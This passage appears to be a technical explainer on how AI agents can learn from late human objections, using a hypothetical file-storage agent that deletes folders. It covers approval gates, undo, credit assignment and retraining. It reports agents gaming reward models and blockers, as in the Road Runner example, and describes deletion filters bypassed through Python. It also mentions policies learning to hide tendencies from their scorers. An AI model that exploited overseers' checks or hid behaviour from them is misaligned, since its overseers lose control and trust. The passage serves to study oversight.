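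Without further human help, the agent in the game then trained a second reward model that treated the suspicious events as bad, and chose acts by the lower of the two models' scores. This restored nearly the best possible play. Averaging the two scores worked much less well, because one model rewarded explosions and the other rewarded rescues. The method suits errors as obvious as the frowning face. On the shared drive, it would probably catch the merge, which looks nothing like the clean-ups that people praised, but it could miss a single project folder.

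A fixed list of acts doesn't depend on the reward model. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' acts into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a known cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. An act is restorable only if someone has recorded the full earlier state, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Their software asks for approval before acts in the last three classes and treats any act it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

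Such a list helps with *L* rather than *p*, and people find it hard to draw up. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the list's labels with an AI assistant, his ratings matched only 75 and were stricter on 67. An act's name may not be enough to determine its class either. In their tests, whether closing a browser tab lost an unsaved draft depended on the browser, the kind of text box and how they reopened the page.

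Lists of forbidden commands can also be bypassed. Many agents work by typing commands, and their software scans the text for dangerous ones. But an agent that can't use the usual delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found that such filters contributed to 52 of their 290 reports. They propose putting controls in the file system itself, which handles the deletion whatever command the agent uses.

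A cautious operator can use the list for a rough value of *L* and the records for *p* on familiar acts, then raise *p* if there is any warning sign. For an act with no record, the operator can set a minimum *p*, say 2%, regardless of the reward model's score. With that minimum, every permanent deletion of an unfamiliar kind needs approval.

### Getting the objection before the act

Saunders and colleagues tried the most direct method, having a person watch every frame of a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours of training. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the move, substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. A separate network, the blocker, was then trained to imitate the person's decisions. It replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed and stayed active throughout, so preventing catastrophes didn't depend on the agent retaining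 what it had learned from the penalties.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The blocker worked less well in Road Runner. The player is a bird running from a coyote, and losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay that level, where it earned more points than on the next one. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The blocker let this happen, presumably because that position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no blocker. The agent had found the blocker's mistakes by searching, just as a planner finds the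 acts that a reward model overrates.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. Deaths fell by a factor of 20, to about one in 10,000 frames. Without any blocking, the rate was one in 200.

They also worked out what this costs in human time:

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong that was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The time was short because an agent that is still learning often enters the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A good agent therefore takes much more time to supervise this way than a bad one. If owners reject one deletion in fifty and a person needs 30 seconds per folder, collecting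 120 examples would take 50 hours, which is feasible for a company.

The harder part would be recognising which acts need approval first. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that an onlooker could see coming and prevent at the last moment. But someone watching the storage agent delete an old folder would not know that its owner will need it in March.

One proposal for saving labour is to call in a person only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. The person needn't be on duty, because the system can hold back the act until someone has reviewed it. That would suit a shared drive, where it matters little whether a folder is deleted tonight or tomorrow. But the novelty detector must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

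The other approach is to ask people about acts the agent hasn't taken. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST, which first trains a world model on random behaviour or safe expert demonstrations. The system uses this model to generate sequences of behaviour, and a person rates each step. A reward model learns from the ratings before a planning agent starts work.

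The system looks for sequences on which several reward models disagree and sequences unlike any it has shown before. It also looks for sequences with very high predicted reward, which expose acts that the reward model overrates, and sequences with very low predicted reward, which teach the model about danger. For the storage agent, the search for high predicted reward would find the merged drive, and the department heads could reject it before any file moved.

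In a simple navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started close to the goal in training and near the trap in the test. Methods that learned from the agent's actual behaviour never learned about the trap, because the agent reached the goal and stopped exploring. Their crash rates stayed between about 70% and 90%, while ReQueST's fell to zero with enough ratings. The raters in these experiments were simulated, but *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) used real people in a simulated 3D world. Safe demonstrations for the world model took them 160 hours, and ratings took 10. The agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often during training than a conventional one.

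ReQueST can only get an objection before the agent acts if the world model predicts what people will object to. In the shared drive example, the sequence it generates would have to continue to day 5 and show the owner looking for her folder.

### Undo and confirmation for language-model agents

Most software that runs coding agents asks the user before risky steps. Users get tired of the questions, and many start approving everything or switch the questions off. So *c* grows with every question, and *q* shrinks as people stop reading. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks and found that their rules would have triggered about 1.6 questions per run, slightly more than asking before every change.

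*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways for agents to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks 84% fewer questions when it may act freely inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The paper found no product that estimates the risk of each act to decide whether to ask, which is roughly what the rule above requires. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simpler gate that blocks some acts, allows others and sends the rest to a person. It sorts acts by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do, but doesn't consider how likely people are to object.

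Clarifying a request often takes the least effort before the agent starts acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a set of tests for whether agents know when to hold back, includes the request "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. An agent fails if it silently picks one. "Tidy the shared drive" is just as vague, and one answer at the start covers every folder.

Asking for approval one step at a time can also hide the harm. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Each step passes its check, but the file sent contains information the user wanted to withhold. The storage agent could also copy a folder to an archive on Monday, delete the original on Tuesday and empty the archive on Friday. Each step looks fine on its own, but together they delete both copies.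 The proposed remedy is to show the approver the combined effect of the steps, compared with what the user originally asked for.

Operators can also make acts easier to undo, which lowers *L* and so the number of questions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and lets the agent return to earlier versions. They gave agents 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In 8, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, the change seemed to fit the agent's goal, so the agent left it for the user to catch. The storage agent would likewise leave its deletion in place, because its goal is to delete old folders. A user who accepts the changes that evening won't catch the deletion either, so the system would have to hold it until the owner has had time to notice. Holding back file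 changes also doesn't help once the agent has leaked a password.

*POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so that the approver can inspect them. If it can't find any, that is a strong reason to ask for approval first. But having recovery steps isn't always enough. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a text file that someone else had since edited, they lost the later edits every time. Similarly, an operator who restores the whole shared drive to day 0 would get the owner's folder back but lose five days of everyone's work. Merging the versions of the text file kept the later edits if they were in a separate paragraph, but if both changes affected the same line, the program left the file for a person to sort out.

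If the operator undoes a deletion by restoring the agent's memory along with the files, the agent loses its record of the objection and may delete the same folder again that night. *AgentRewind* (2026) and *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describe methods that return an agent to an earlier state but let it keep what it learned from the failed attempt.

Few agents can undo their actions yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, was rarer still. It also points out that when an agent acts, it has to record what it would need to undo the action later. Without that record, an operator who learns of a bad decision weeks later can't tell which actions followed from it.

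## Matching a late objection to the act it is about

When the owner complains on day 6, the storage agent has done six days of other work. Its latest act might be moving some old installers to the bin, which nobody minds. If the company's software attaches the −10 to that act, the reward model learns to penalize binning installers but still scores the deletion of project folders at +3. The agent then leaves installers alone and deletes the next project folder.

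Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier act a reward or an objection applies to. Most methods for doing this with human feedback come from experiments in which a person watches a robot or a simple game and presses a button for "good" or "bad". The delay in these experiments is little more than the person's reaction time.

### Shifting the feedback by a fixed delay

The simplest method assumes that the delay is always the same. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced COACH, an algorithm that adjusts the agent's policy directly from a trainer's feedback, without a reward model. The robot in the paper chose an act every 33 milliseconds. People typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond to what they see, so COACH credited each signal to the act six steps earlier, a shift of 0.198 seconds. The robot learned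 five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, applied the method in the 3D game Minecraft, where a shift of one step, just over a second, worked for them. They note that the right setting depends on the trainer and the task. A shift of six steps in Minecraft would have matched feedback to acts more than six seconds old.

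COACH also applies part of each signal to earlier acts, multiplying the share by a factor λ for each step into the past. For the ordinary +1 and −1 signals λ was 0.95, so the share halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a strong +4 signal λ was 0.9999, so the share took nearly four minutes to halve, which was longer than it took to train any of the behaviours. A +4 therefore rewarded almost everything the robot had done so far. That helps when a trainer wants to reward a long sequence, but an objection that reached back so far would penalise many harmless acts.

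On the shared drive, a fixed shift of six days would match this owner's complaint to the right day. But another owner might not open her folder until the end of the quarter and complain on day 80. With the same shift, the agent would be blamed for whatever it did on day 74.

MacGlashan and colleagues also found that people judge an act partly by what came before it. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people whose dog had previously behaved badly gave its first step an average of +9.8, while people whose dog had behaved well gave it −10.8. Someone who objects to an act may therefore be partly comparing it with how the agent was behaving at the time. If the company has updated the agent since then, the engineer should record which version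 carried out the act.

### Spreading the feedback over several acts

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, allowed for delays that vary. Their method, TAMER, fits a reward model to the trainer's feedback and picks the act with the highest predicted feedback. It assigns credit with a probability density *f* over the possible delays. If an act began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its credit is

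cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

TAMER gives each act a credit equal to the probability that the trainer's signal was about that act. The credits add up to 1 because TAMER assumes that each signal is about exactly one act.

Knox and Stone tried this in a game in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as an act ends, that act gets no credit, because the assumed delay is at least 0.2 seconds. The act before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

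The same calculation works for delays measured in days. Suppose the storage team receives a −10 objection with no details. The agent renamed a folder one day ago, binned some installers two days ago and deleted a project folder three days ago. The probabilities that the objection is about acts of those ages, estimated from past complaints, are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the three acts receive −2, −3 and −5. If the deletion caused the complaint, it receives only half the penalty it should, and the other half goes to the two unrelated acts.

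Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, a version of the method for neural networks, used the credits differently. Every recent act gets the full label *h*, here −10, and the credit determines how much an error on that label counts in training:

cᵢ · (r̂(aᵢ) − h)²

Suppose each of the three acts also has one earlier rating of +3, counted at full weight. The best-fitting scores are then about +0.8 for renaming, 0 for binning installers and −1.3 for deleting the project folder. If leaving things alone scores +1, the agent stops doing all three.

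In games, such errors mostly average out. The trainer gives many signals, and the acts surrounding the one at fault vary from signal to signal, so the act at fault is blamed most consistently. After 15 minutes of feedback, Warnell and colleagues' agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people did.

TAMER doesn't update the reward model when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or left. Silence therefore doesn't remove an undeserved penalty, so binning the installers stays penalized until someone approves of it.

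### What happens when the agent ignores the delay

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, treated the delay as random and measured what happens when a learner ignores it. They started from a deep Q-network, or DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each act will eventually lead to. DQN-TAMER trains two networks separately. One, Q, learns from the task's own reward, such as a point for reaching the exit of a maze. The other, H, learns from human feedback, which it spreads over recent acts. The agent chooses the act with the highest value of

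α_q · Q + α_h · H

Both weights start at 1, but α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so human feedback guides early exploration and then fades out.

A program simulated the human, giving +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. The feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. DQN-TAMER incorrectly treated all three delays as equally likely. An ordinary DQN, run for comparison, added each signal to the reward for the agent's latest act, so 70% of the signals were applied to the wrong act. When the agent stepped away from the goal and then turned back, this DQN often added the −1 to the reward for the step that corrected the mistake.

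In the maze, the DQN with added human feedback did better than a plain DQN when the feedback was immediate, but only about as well when it was delayed. Arakawa and colleagues write that ignoring the delay can make feedback harmful to learning, but in the maze the delay only removed the benefit of the feedback.

DQN-TAMER did best even though its assumption about the delays was wrong, which is encouraging for an operator who can only guess how long owners take to notice. But the assumed delays did cover the right range, zero to two steps. If an operator assumes that owners always complain within a week, the method will assign no blame to a deletion that someone notices after a month.

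Fading out the weight on human feedback would be a bad idea for the storage agent. The maze agent could eventually do without that feedback safely because its programmed reward was correct. The storage agent's nearest equivalent to that reward is free space, so if it gradually stopped counting objections, it would go back to deleting whatever is large.

### From seconds to days

According to Knox and Stone, an attentive trainer removes most of the credit assignment problem, because she considers an act's long-term effects and responds within moments. They left for future work the tasks where the behaviour is hidden or its results come late, and the shared drive is such a task. The owner wasn't watching when the agent acted. She objects to a missing folder, and may not know that an agent was involved.

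The storage agent also has far more candidate acts than the car game, which had three for each signal. If the agent carries out 200 acts a day, it has carried out 1,200 by day 6, and spreading a −10 evenly over them lowers each act's score by less than 0.01, so the deletion's score would hardly change. A trainer in a game gives signals steadily, while the company might get only one complaint a month about this kind of folder, which is too few for the errors to average out.

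Reaction time is also much the same whatever the trainer is reacting to, but the time someone takes to notice that a folder is gone depends on the folder. They will notice a missing current project the next day, but won't notice that last year's tax records are missing until April. A single distribution of delays for the whole drive would be wrong for both, so the operator needs one for each kind of folder.

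The operator can also take into account that some acts draw more objections than others, which timing alone leaves out. By Bayes' rule, the credit becomes

cᵢ = pᵢ · f(dᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ · f(dⱼ)

where pᵢ is how often people object to acts of that kind and f(dᵢ) is how likely a delay of that length is. Suppose owners object to 2% of project-folder deletions but only 0.1% of renamings and binned installers. The −10 from the earlier example then divides into −0.2 for renaming, −0.3 for the installers and −9.5 for the deletion. The rates can come from the same records of past objections that help the operator decide when the agent should ask first.

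Even with good rates, it can be wrong to assume that an objection is about a single act. Some losses take several steps. For example, an agent might archive a folder, delete the original, and later empty the archive. The complaint is then about all three steps.

An objection in words avoids most of this problem. If the owner writes that the Henderson folder is missing, an engineer can search the agent's log for that name and attribute the complaint entirely to the deletion, however late it arrives. A complaint form that requires the folder's name would be easy to add and would help more than a better delay distribution.

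Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, had a similar idea for a robot called Nexi. People sometimes react to what a robot seems about to do, and matching by timing alone would assign that reaction to the previous act. So Nexi announced its next act aloud while still carrying out the current one, and the trainer had one pair of buttons for acts in progress or just finished and another pair for announced acts. If the storage agent messages owners at each deletion, the message could include an "I need this" link containing the log entry number, so that a click identifies the act even if the owner writes nothing.

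To make the log searchable, each entry needs the time, the agent's version, and an identifier that stays the same if someone renames or moves the folder. With a good log, people will sometimes find that the agent wasn't responsible, for example because a colleague deleted the folder by hand.

### Finding the faulty step in a long log

Finding the deletion in the log may not reveal why the agent deleted the folder. A language-model agent can take dozens of steps on a task, and its log contains the text it wrote at each one. Suppose that at step 4 the agent misread the date the folder was last opened, so it moved the folder to the bin at step 9 and emptied the bin at step 12.

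Researchers disagree about which step to call faulty. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, choose the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed, which here is step 4. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which the task can no longer succeed. That is step 12, because until then the agent could still have taken the folder out of the bin. Step 4 is more useful for preventing the next mistake, and step 12 for deciding where to require approval.

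Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of several language-model agents working together. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the agent and step at fault, a little under half an hour per failure, and were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The researchers then tested three ways of having a language model do the same task. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake.

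The best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero. When given the whole log at once, GPT-4o found the exact step in about 4% of the logs from the more complex, hand-built system, but came within five steps in 43%.

Knowing the right answer to the task raised the step-by-step method's score from 15% to 26% on short logs but made no clear difference on long ones. An engineer with a late objection is in the easier position of knowing the right answer, because the owner has already said that the agent should have kept the folder.

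In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent commercial models on the same benchmark and found that they do much better than older ones.

| Model | Right step, short logs (9 steps on average) | Right step, long logs (29 steps on average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
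| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

The ranking on long logs means little, because the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 such logs. If so, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by a single log.

Some of the errors occur even though the model has the information it needs to find the faulty step. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to identify that step. With the best prompt, Qwen 7B, a small open model, named the right step in 14% of short logs. The probe identified it in 48%, close to the commercial models' results. The researchers raised the accuracy of Qwen's own answers to 30% by strengthening the connection between the parts of the network that locate the step and those that produce the answer. To do this, an operator needs access to the model's weights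 and a set of failures that people have already labelled.

If a company let a model with 39% accuracy assign blame in long logs automatically, about six in ten of its answers would be wrong. The model's answer is still a reasonable guide to where an engineer should start reading. Its answers may also be more reliable when combined. When Zhang and colleagues added up the answers over many logs, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, though they were often wrong about single cases.

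For the storage agent, the engineer can attach the −10 to deleting the folder, which is certain from the log, and store the suspected cause separately. If the agent did misread the date at step 4, developers also need to fix how it reads dates, because a better reward model won't stop it from mistaking an active folder for an old one.

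## Retraining on people's later reactions

Once an engineer has matched the owner's complaint to the right log entry, the company has a new label: −10 for deleting an old project folder. The label still has to change what the agent does, which usually takes five steps:

1. The storage team collects reactions, such as complaints, restored files and owners' answers to questions, and stores each with the log entry it concerns.
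2. Engineers turn each reaction into a label, which scores one act, or a comparison, which records which of two acts a person prefers.
3. Developers retrain the reward model on the old and new data.
4. They retrain the policy against the new reward model.
5. They test the new version and put it into service.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the first four steps ran at the same time. People compared clips of the agent's recent play, the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, and the agent trained on the reward model's current scores. A company that waits days for owners to notice their folders are missing will more likely run the steps in rounds.

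In the second step, comparisons are often a better choice than scores. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. In simulated robotics tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons also did much better than one trained on exact scores, though in Atari games neither did consistently better.

A complaint is about only one action, so a second action is needed for a comparison. KEEP is the obvious choice, since an owner who objects to a deletion would have preferred the folder to stay. *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, an essay on supervising capable AI systems, suggests asking the AI which alternative would have been better, then having a person compare that alternative with the original action. The storage agent might propose moving the folder to cheaper storage, which the owner may like as much as leaving it in place.

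Developers can also generate comparisons without asking anyone. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of an expert's play and marked the expert's as better. This helped in three games that are hard to explore, but it hurt in Breakout, where the expert had missed the best strategy. A company could likewise mark its storage engineers' manual clean-ups as better than the agent's, if those engineers were careful.

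### How one comparison moves other scores

Developers fit the reward model by making the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ · log P(1 preferred to 2) + μ₂ · log P(2 preferred to 1) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. P is the probability that the reward model assigns to each answer, using the formula in the first section. The values of μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person preferred the first option, 0 and 1 if she preferred the second, and ½ each if she liked both equally. When the options are clips or longer records, the reward model adds up its scores over all the steps in each.

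With DELETE at +3 and KEEP at +1, the reward model gives a 12% chance that the owner will choose KEEP. She chooses KEEP, so the loss on her comparison is −log 0.12, or about 2.1. If she had chosen DELETE, the loss would have been 0.13. Training moves the scores further when the model gave a lower probability to the option she chose.

It also moves the scores of similar acts. Suppose a simple reward model adds up one weight for each feature of an act. The deleted folder has three features: the act is a deletion, nobody had opened the folder for two years, and it holds project files. KEEP has a single feature of its own. Each training step lowers the weights behind DELETE, and raises the weight behind KEEP, by

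η · (1 − P)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the owner's choice and η is the step size, here 0.5. In the first step that is 0.5 × 0.88, or 0.44 per weight.

| Act | Features in common with the deletion | Before | After one step | After two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete an old project folder | 3 | +3.0 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| Delete old meeting recordings | 2 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
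| Delete last week's temporary files | 1 | +3.0 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| Keep | 0 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

After two steps, the agent keeps old project folders and still deletes temporary files. It also keeps old meeting recordings, although nobody had complained about their deletion. That may be what people want, or it may fill the drive with recordings nobody will play. The score for deleting temporary files has dropped for no good reason, but the training data still contains older comparisons that favour deleting them, and these will push the score back up.

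A neural network learns its own features, and nobody can list them, so developers have to score a range of acts before and after retraining to find out how widely an objection has affected the scores.

Comparisons leave out how strongly people feel, which matters especially for rare losses. Suppose that 98 out of 100 owners are happy that the agent deleted their folders and two wish it hadn't. The best-fitting scores then put DELETE ahead by log(98/2), or 3.9 points, whether the two owners lost an hour's work or a major contract. Numerical labels can record this difference. If 98 owners give +3 and two give −10, the average is +2.7 and deletion is still the better policy. If the two give −500, the average is about −7 and the agent should keep the folders. So a company that worries about rare, severe losses should ask owners how bad the loss was.

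### Why the policy needs its own update

Developers use the reward model only during training, so new scores don't change a trained policy until they retrain it. Even then, its behavior may change slowly. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, has the policy attempt the same task several times and then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the old policy deletes 99% of old project folders and makes eight attempts at each task. In 92% of the groups, all eight attempts are deletions. They all score −10, so none beats the average and the policy learns nothing from the group. If it deletes 99.9% of the time, this happens in over 99% of groups. Developers may first have to show such a policy examples of keeping folders, so that its attempts vary enough for GRPO to correct it.

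Leike and colleagues call the general problem the reward-result gap, the difference between what the reward model rewards and what the policy appears to pursue. They list other causes, such as rewards that are too rare or the wrong size, and training that stalls because of badly chosen settings.

### Why feedback has to continue during training

Three papers from 2017 and 2018 established that a reward model needs new feedback for as long as the agent trains against it. The endless Pong volleys came from the first paper, in runs where Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start. They attribute the volleys to the agent's play changing as it learns. The early comparisons cover only early play, so the reward model captures only part of what people want, and an agent that maximises that part can behave bizarrely.

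Ibarz and colleagues ran a stricter test on nine Atari games. An agent first learned from an expert's demonstrations, then trained for 50 million steps while the reward model received up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them spread over the whole run. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though its reward model was fully trained from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward climbed while its real score collapsed.

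The same reward model had worked well for the first agent because they were trained together. Whenever a loophole became common in the first agent's play, it showed up in the clips and was marked as bad in the next comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the feedback. With continuing feedback, performance sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong, but performance then recovered.

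Later in 2018, Leike and colleagues concluded more generally that people should give feedback while the agent trains, so that the reward model keeps up with the situations the agent encounters. They added that the agent should help decide when it needs feedback, because otherwise people would have to watch it constantly. But they wrote that whether better reward models can stop agents from gaming them in practice is "arguably one of the biggest open questions" in the field.

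These experiments tested continuing feedback under favourable conditions. Most of the comparisons came from a program that knew the game's true score and answered at once, and exploiting a loophole in an Atari game does no harm while the behaviour is becoming common enough to notice. On the shared drive, the reward model can receive labels every day, but none will cover a new kind of mistake until the first owner notices it, so until then the model is no better than a frozen one at judging that mistake.

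Researchers also disagree about whether people can supply feedback fast enough. Some think developers already collect it during training and that this deals with most exploitation. Others argue that a little feedback has a large effect at present because it mostly brings out abilities a language model already has. Teaching a model to do things no person can do would take far more training, and the agent might find the reward model's errors before people could correct them. The storage agent needs no superhuman ability to decide which folders to keep, but people take time to notice its mistakes.

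### What repeated rounds achieve

Companies that train language models on human feedback often repeat the procedure, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a rater picked the better answer in each pair. A new reward model was trained on these choices, and the policy was then trained against it. The rater was a much larger reward model standing in for people, so the researchers could measure true quality exactly.

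In the first round, true quality fell below zero once training had moved the policy far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, quality stayed positive even at that distance, and the reward model's scores were much closer to the rater's. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds. Some exploitation of the reward model remained after the fourth round in every version of the procedure tested.

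They also compared ways of carrying information from one round to the next. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from several rounds had no clear advantage over using the latest one, although with a larger reward model, averaging did almost as well as training on all the comparisons. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million, which is tiny by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for large models.

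Developers need to be careful about pooling old and new labels when objections come late. The rater's judgments never changed in this experiment, so old comparisons were as reliable as new ones. On the shared drive, someone may have given the deletion +3 on day 0, before the owner gave it −10 on day 6. Keeping both labels gives an average of −3.5, which understates the harm, so the later label should replace the earlier one. Day-0 approvals of other project-folder deletions are doubtful too, and developers could give them less weight until the owners have had time to object.

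Late objections also limit how often retraining is worthwhile. If a company retrains every night but owners take five days to notice a missing folder, the first five rounds contain plenty of early approval but no objections to anything the agent has deleted since the first night. Each of those rounds moves the policy further in a direction that nobody has been able to judge yet. Shorter, less frequent training runs, with time for reactions between them, would be safer.

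### Starting again from an earlier checkpoint

Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. They can apply a corrected reward model to the latest copy or go back to an earlier one. One proposal makes going back a routine part of training:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Collect people's feedback on what the new policy does.
3. Retrain the reward model on that feedback.
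4. Put the policy back to the last checkpoint and train it again, this time against the new reward model.

Developers could retrain on people's later reactions once per checkpoint or repeat the process until people approve of the result. They would then use the first policy only to find the reward model's errors, and discard it.

The argument for retraining is that rewarding a bad act strengthens whatever part of the network produced it. Later penalties may remove that tendency, but they may also teach the policy to hide it from the people and models that score it. Returning the policy to a checkpoint from before the mistake prevents both the strengthening and the hiding. Critics reply that these errors mostly just increase the amount of feedback needed. They care about the final policy, and they expect a reward model's failures to appear early, do little harm and give developers a commercial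 reason to fix them. Both sides expect the proposal to need more human feedback than ordinary training. The amount of extra feedback would be a useful measure of the burden that unreliable reward models impose.

Experiments by Wolf and colleagues give the proposal some indirect support. They compared policies that restarted each round from the original model, before any reward training, with policies that carried on from the previous round. Restarting was the most reliable. Policies that carried on often couldn't recover once they had exploited a reward model, and their average quality never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a mixture of the old and new weights led to steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs. The researchers attributed the failure to the policy trying too few different answers after so much training. The policy that deletes 99%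 of old folders has the same problem, which doesn't involve any hidden tendency. Restarting also has a drawback, because the policy loses everything useful that it learned in earlier rounds.

The right checkpoint for the storage agent is one saved before the policy learned to delete old project folders. If some owners object only after three months, the company needs checkpoints more than three months old. Testing the new policy on a copy of the drive wouldn't bring the objections sooner, because owners don't look for their files in a copy.

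### Which acts people should judge

If a company learns only from complaints, the acts that people notice decide what the agent learns. Suppose it counts silence as a score of zero. An act's average feedback is then

q(a) · r(a)

where r(a) is how good the act really is and q(a) is the chance that someone reacts to it. Deleting an old archive might be worth −10, but if people notice only 5% of the time, its average feedback is −0.5. Moving the shared templates to another folder might be worth −2, and if people notice half the time, its average is −1. An agent trained on these averages would sooner delete the archive than move the templates, although the deletion does five times as much harm.

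Christiano's remedy is counterfactual oversight, which he describes in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. After the agent has decided what to do, a random draw picks a small share of its decisions for a person to judge, and those judgements become training data. Because the draw is random, q is the same for every act, so the act with the best average feedback is also the best act. The method is called counterfactual because a person would have judged the other decisions if the draw had come out differently.

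Drawing cases at random after the agent has made its decisions makes the training cases a fair sample of the real ones. In the usual practice, developers label examples first and then release the agent into situations that may be quite different. As long as the agent can't predict which cases people will judge, it can't treat them differently, so an agent that does well on those cases must also do well on the rest. If reviewers only looked at the engineering department's folders, the agent could learn to be careful only there. Christiano thinks that most systems won't need anything so strict, and that ordinary developers already come close when they keep labelling data after release. He finds the method useful mainly because it shows that there is a solution that takes fairly few resources.

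Since people judge only a few acts, they can judge them thoroughly. Suppose the agent performs 200 acts a day and the company reviews 2% of them. A reviewer with four hours can spend an hour on each of the four acts, looking through the folder and calling its owner. Reviewing all 200 acts in the same four hours would leave 72 seconds for each.

But the guarantee covers only the agent's average performance. If one act in a thousand destroys something important, the agent does this about every five days, and a 2% sample will catch it about once in 250 days, after it has happened some 50 times. Complaints are better for finding such cases, and the approval rules described earlier are better for preventing them. The guarantee also depends on the reviewer. If she judges the deletion on day 0 and misses the problem, her label is wrong even though the sample is random. If she waits 30 days to judge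 it properly, her label describes how the agent behaved a month earlier.

A company can use both the random sample and the complaints if it tracks which labels came from which source. The random sample gives the true rate of bad deletions, and the complaints supply examples of them. If developers mix the two without adjusting for the source of each label, angry owners will be heavily overrepresented in the reward model's training data, which may stop the agent from deleting anything.

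### Learning from complaints, edits and follow-up messages

People often react to an agent's work without being asked. They thank it, repeat a request, correct a file it changed or restore a folder from the bin. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained language models on existing conversations and found that users' corrections and complaints improved the models on reasoning and other tasks. The paper used a fixed set of conversations and left continual updates to a model in use for future work.

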